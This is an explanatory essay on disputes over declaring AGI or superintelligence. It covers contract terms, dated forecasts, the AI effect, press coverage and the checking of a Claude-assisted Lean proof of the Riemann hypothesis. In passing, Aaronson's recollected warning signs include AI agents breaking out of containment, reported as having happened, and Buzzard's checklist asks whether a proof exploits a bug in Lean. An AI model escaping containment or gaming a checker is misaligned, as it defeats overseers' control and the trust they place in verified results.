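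Fixed tests are the easiest to apply, but they are also easy to specify badly in advance. A developer could train a system to pass Metaculus's four tasks while it remained poor at most other things. A very capable system could also fail to qualify because a contest has closed or an answer key is wrong. Even with fixed tests, Metaculus's staff must judge whether a Turing test was well designed. In their bet, Marcus and Brundage tried to reduce the risk of missing a capable system by letting judges credit a task that nobody has formally attempted.

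A panel can disregard a flawed test, but its ruling depends on its members. Suppose nine experts agree on what a system can do but disagree on whether AGI requires long-term memory, and they vote five to four that the system is AGI. Replacing one member could reverse the ruling without any new evidence. Publishing the definition and the members' reasons would make the ruling easier to understand, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

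An interested party usually knows the system best, but it can also choose when to declare a milestone. OpenAI's board could have declared AGI early to regain its technology or stayed silent to please Microsoft, and outsiders would have had trouble telling either from an honest judgement. Adding a panel to rule on the board's declaration protected Microsoft from an early declaration but did not address silence. For that, the contract would have needed to let someone else ask the panel for a ruling.

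The April 2026 terms avoid all these problems by using dates. OpenAI will stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft after 2030, or earlier if the payments reach the cap, regardless of how much its systems have improved.

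## How the disputes have shaped public debate

People argue about most AGI claims in newspapers and on social media, not before a panel or a judge, and each side accuses the other of changing the rules. Believers say that sceptics "move the goalposts" by demanding something harder every time a machine succeeds. Sceptics say that companies weaken the standard until their newest product meets it. The best way to test either charge is to look at what people said before they knew the result.

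### Who changed their criterion?

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on some signs that it was time to panic. These included AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In September 2026 he wrote that these prophecies had come true. He accused doubters of a "shell game" in which they deny ever having doubted the latest result and say they will take notice only when the next one arrives.

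Aaronson was a little early, since the only claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem at the time was OpenAI's for Navier–Stokes, which nobody had independently confirmed. His shell game comparison also treats sceptics as a single imaginary person. If one sceptic asked for a great proof in 2006 and a different one asks for a self-driving car today, neither has changed their standard. Dated statements by named sceptics are better evidence of whether anyone has.

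| Who and when | What they said | Has it happened? | What they said later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist, 1979 | Programs that can beat anyone at chess will be "programs of general intelligence" | A program that only played chess beat the world champion in 1997 | In 1996, that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | AGI will "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Not shown | In September 2026, Brockman welcomed "the AGI era" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" |
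| LeCun, 2022 | Machines should learn as a teenager does, who can drive after "about 20 hours of practice" | Not shown | In November 2026, the same thing |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI will be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025 | No agreed test | In July 2025, that an "intelligence Big Bang" was beginning; in November 2026, that superintelligence had arrived |
| Marcus and Brundage, December 2024 | Eight of ten listed tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence | Open until the end of 2027 | In September 2026, Marcus said he knew of no AI that had done any of them |
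| Terence Tao, mathematician, October 2026 | Proving the Riemann hypothesis will take something beyond current AI | Wrong within about five weeks | In November 2026, that the proof was the least digested of three new results |

Musk's forecast comes from PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*, and his July 2025 remark comes from Windows Central's *Elon Musk says we're in the "intelligence big bang"*. Tao made his prediction on a podcast. The table relies on Zador's report of it in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, so Tao's exact words may have been more careful.

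Six statements are too few to show how sceptics or companies behave in general, but these give little support to the charge that sceptics change their criteria. LeCun and Marcus are asking for what they asked for years ago. Tao made a forecast that turned out wrong, but he didn't change a criterion. Only Hofstadter changed his mind about what an achievement proved, and he said so openly.

The charge against companies fits OpenAI better, because Brockman neither argued that Astra met the Charter's condition nor explained why the condition had been a bad one. Musk's forecast couldn't be checked when its date arrived, because he never said how anyone would tell that an AI was smarter than every individual person.

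### The AI effect

Hofstadter's change of mind is a standard example of what AI researchers call the AI effect, in which people stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck described the pattern in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of the field, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Researchers find this shifting standard unfair because it means they can never succeed.

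But Hofstadter had a good reason to drop his old criterion, which depended on the belief that playing chess better than anyone required a general mind. IBM's Deep Blue then showed that this belief was false, because it could play that well by searching through enormous numbers of moves but couldn't hold a conversation or play draughts.

This suggests that revising a criterion is justified only if the way a machine succeeded, and not just the fact that it did, shows that the task doesn't require the ability people thought it did. Anyone who revises a criterion should also apply the same reasoning to people. For example, someone who decides that chess takes only calculation should be a little less impressed by grandmasters.

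Reactions to the Riemann proof in November 2026 show how hard the rule is to apply. Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute force. He writes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. If so, the problem may not have needed as deep an insight as people expected. But human mathematicians also make discoveries by combining known methods, and few people call that brute force.

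The mathematician Eugenia Cheng went further, writing that she doesn't consider the proof to be mathematics at all, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* She compared it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter and calling it mountaineering. Her point is about what mathematics is for, though it sounds like the AI effect. A helicopter doesn't help someone whose goal is to climb, but it would satisfy someone who only wanted to know what was at the top.

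### Headlines and findings

Jones and Bergen's Turing test experiment made the news twice, in 2025 as a preprint and in 2026 as a journal article. BGR's headline was "Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans". GPT-4.5 did this only when it had its persona prompt.

Readers of both rounds of coverage could easily have thought that a second experiment had confirmed GPT-4.5's win rate, but both rounds described the same games. The new part was the 15-minute replication with GPT-5, whose weaker result makes a less interesting headline.

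Coverage of Astra's launch was more careful about the main claim. In their headlines, Live Science reported that OpenAI "claims" the AGI era has begun, and Information Age added that experts disagree. Attributing the claim to OpenAI was, if anything, slightly too strong, because Brockman was giving his own view. The Next Web and others also compared ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses. These comparisons misled people more than the word AGI did, because readers can discount an executive's opinion, but few would think to ask which harness produced a score.

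Misleading reports about the Riemann hypothesis appeared months before anyone proved it. In August 2026, Anthropic announced progress on a related problem about prime numbers, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* corrected the misleading reports. Three months later, a Claude model helped prove the hypothesis. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) then asked in its headline whether "The Singularity" was upon us. Its summary said not yet, since people still set the agenda, but added in the same sentence that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", without saying which threshold it meant.

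### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the points where the zeta function equals zero. Some of these are the negative even numbers, and Riemann thought all the others were complex numbers with a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, mathematicians can estimate how many prime numbers lie below any number with the smallest possible error.

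On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude. They had worked on it for about six weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. In a note excerpted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he found the right setting for combining two ideas and that Claude then "far outpaced" him.

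He published no ordinary written proof. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any such code from an AI, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

- Does the statement in the code match the real problem?
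- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

The first question matters because a program could define "zero" or "prime" in a way that makes the theorem trivially true. Two tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the Riemann hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib, Lean users' shared library of definitions and proofs. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of them have been proved unable to accept a wrong proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished his own checks by 27 November and that the proof passed all the main ones.

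This is much stronger confirmation than the Navier–Stokes result has received. Torres describes an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that OpenAI's Lean proof of that result doesn't correspond to its written proof. Alpöge avoided the problem because he had no written proof to compare.

By early December there was hardly any reasonable doubt that the hypothesis was true, but Buzzard could still say that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). No journal had published a readable account, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Others have since cut the code to 300,000 lines or fewer, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, which should help people understand it. The certificate covers Riemann's original hypothesis, while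 Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general version.

The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". They require general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Unless the institute changes the rules, it can't award the prize before December 2028.

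### Musk and LeCun on superintelligence

Two days after the announcement, Musk wrote on X: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical time when AI far surpasses people and makes technology change too fast to predict. El Cronista (2026) notes that Musk didn't say which model he meant and gave no specific evidence in the post, though he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence the day before.

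LeCun replied within hours. "We have superintelligence but we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving," he wrote, according to NDTV (2026). Level 5 means a car can drive itself in all conditions. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while Musk, who runs Tesla, has billions of hours of training data. He also said that no robot comes close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do.

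One user replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. This is a fair point, since LeCun himself stresses how much children learn from watching the world. But 17 years of waking life is only about 100,000 hours, and a billion hours of driving data is 10,000 times as much. Another user pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's comparison is uneven here, because a teenager with 20 hours of practice can't drive safely in all conditions either.

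More fundamentally, Musk and LeCun mean different things by superintelligence. If a system needs only to beat the best people at something very hard, Claude and Alpöge's proof is excellent evidence of superintelligence, though a human expert steered the work. But Deep Blue also met that standard in 1997. If a system has to beat people at nearly everything, LeCun is right that driving and housework count, and a proof is little evidence that a system can do either.

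Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, tried to connect the two meanings. In a post that day, he argued that proving the Riemann hypothesis is harder than almost anything else people do with their minds. Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* reports that he considered the atomic bomb a "homework problem" by comparison. He wrote that missing knowledge and context hold AI back in other fields, and that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

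Wang assumes that all mental work lies on one scale of difficulty, so whoever can do the hardest task can do the rest. Mathematics is a special case because a computer can check every step, so a model can fail thousands of times and keep trying until a proof passes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could be dangerous, drew a narrower conclusion from the same proof. thezvi quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He thinks this includes building better AI, which is why the result alarms him. Running a school or settling a strike doesn't obviously qualify, because nobody can test a thousand answers before choosing one.

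Yudkowsky also said that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other mathematical result, and that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. This is the best reply to anyone who now says the problem was never a good test. They may have an argument, but they should explain why hardly anybody made it before 20 November.

### From AGI to superintelligence

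For years, AI companies described their goal as AGI, as OpenAI did in its Charter, but more of them now talk about superintelligence. Meta, for example, calls its research division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Windows Central reported in 2025 that Altman expected AGI within five years and thought it would have surprisingly little effect on society, while he expected superintelligence to speed up scientific breakthroughs tenfold. If AGI changes that little, companies have less reason to make it their goal.

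The American government has adopted the newer term, "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed what Forbes reported as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". A few days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. The Chinese statement, as The Express Tribune reported it, called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Washington said both sides had agreed to its term, and Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. The two governments can discuss the same incidents under either name, but the Chinese name covers any AI system, while the American one suggests that the talks are about a kind of machine whose existence people dispute.

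People still use the older term, AGI. Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" in the same month as the accord, and in November Shane Legg, who suggested the term and later co-founded Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Legg's forecast makes sense only if AGI hasn't arrived yet, but within the same few weeks one well-known figure was saying that superintelligence already had.

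Replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" doesn't settle the argument about definitions because, as NDTV points out, neither term has an agreed threshold. But a company that says it is working on superintelligence avoids the awkward question of whether it ever reached AGI, and by whose definition.

### What people believe has been reached

Surveys rarely ask whether AGI already exists, and the closest ones are older than the current models. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". People who think a method won't lead to AGI presumably don't think it already has, but they answered before GPT-5 and the later Astra.

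In the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, from 2026, experts forecast when most of them would agree that AGI exists, so they evidently didn't think most of them agreed already. But the survey's definition of AGI is among the strictest in use, and some of the same experts might say that AGI exists under a looser one.

The best-known figure on public opinion concerns sentience, the ability to have feelings. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked a representative sample of American adults whether any existing AI was sentient, and one in five thought so. This doesn't measure belief in AGI, since someone can think a chatbot has feelings without thinking it could do most jobs, and vice versa. But it does show that a sizeable minority attributed human qualities to machines well before any executive announced the AGI era.

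None of these surveys measured opinion before and after a declaration. Nobody can therefore say whether Brockman, Huang or Musk changed anyone's mind.

### Effects on money, rules and trust

These disputes have had some documented effects. Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote a contract that had depended on AGI, and the Clay Institute is reconsidering how its prize rules apply to a proof made with AI. Alpöge had his result on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it, because the company was about to list its shares, according to an AP report carried by Mint. The announcement came in the same week as the listing.

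The timing of the proof doesn't show that it raised Anthropic's share price, or that Anthropic timed it to do so. Alpöge said that he would have finished earlier if he could, and the proof turned out to be correct, which it didn't need to be to serve as publicity. Measuring its effect on the price would be difficult because analysts usually compare a share's movement after some news with its normal behaviour, and Anthropic's shares had only begun trading that week.

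There is just as little evidence that the disputes have shaped regulation. The White House accord has "Super Intelligence" in its title, but its main commitments, as the Associated Press described them, are internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could adopt all three without deciding whether it had built a superintelligence. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide cap on AI development, according to Hindustan Times. His call shows that people inside the companies now favour limits, but it isn't a law, and the recent security incidents are at least as likely to have prompted it as any argument about definitions.

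Repeated announcements that AGI has arrived could teach people to ignore the next one, even if it is true, though this is conjecture. Defector's writer showed this kind of distrust on reading Alpöge's note, at first thinking it might be publicity for the share listing. The proof was checked within a day, so the doubt didn't last. Declarations of AGI have no equivalent of Lean, so someone who distrusts the person making one has no quick way to find out whether the distrust is deserved.
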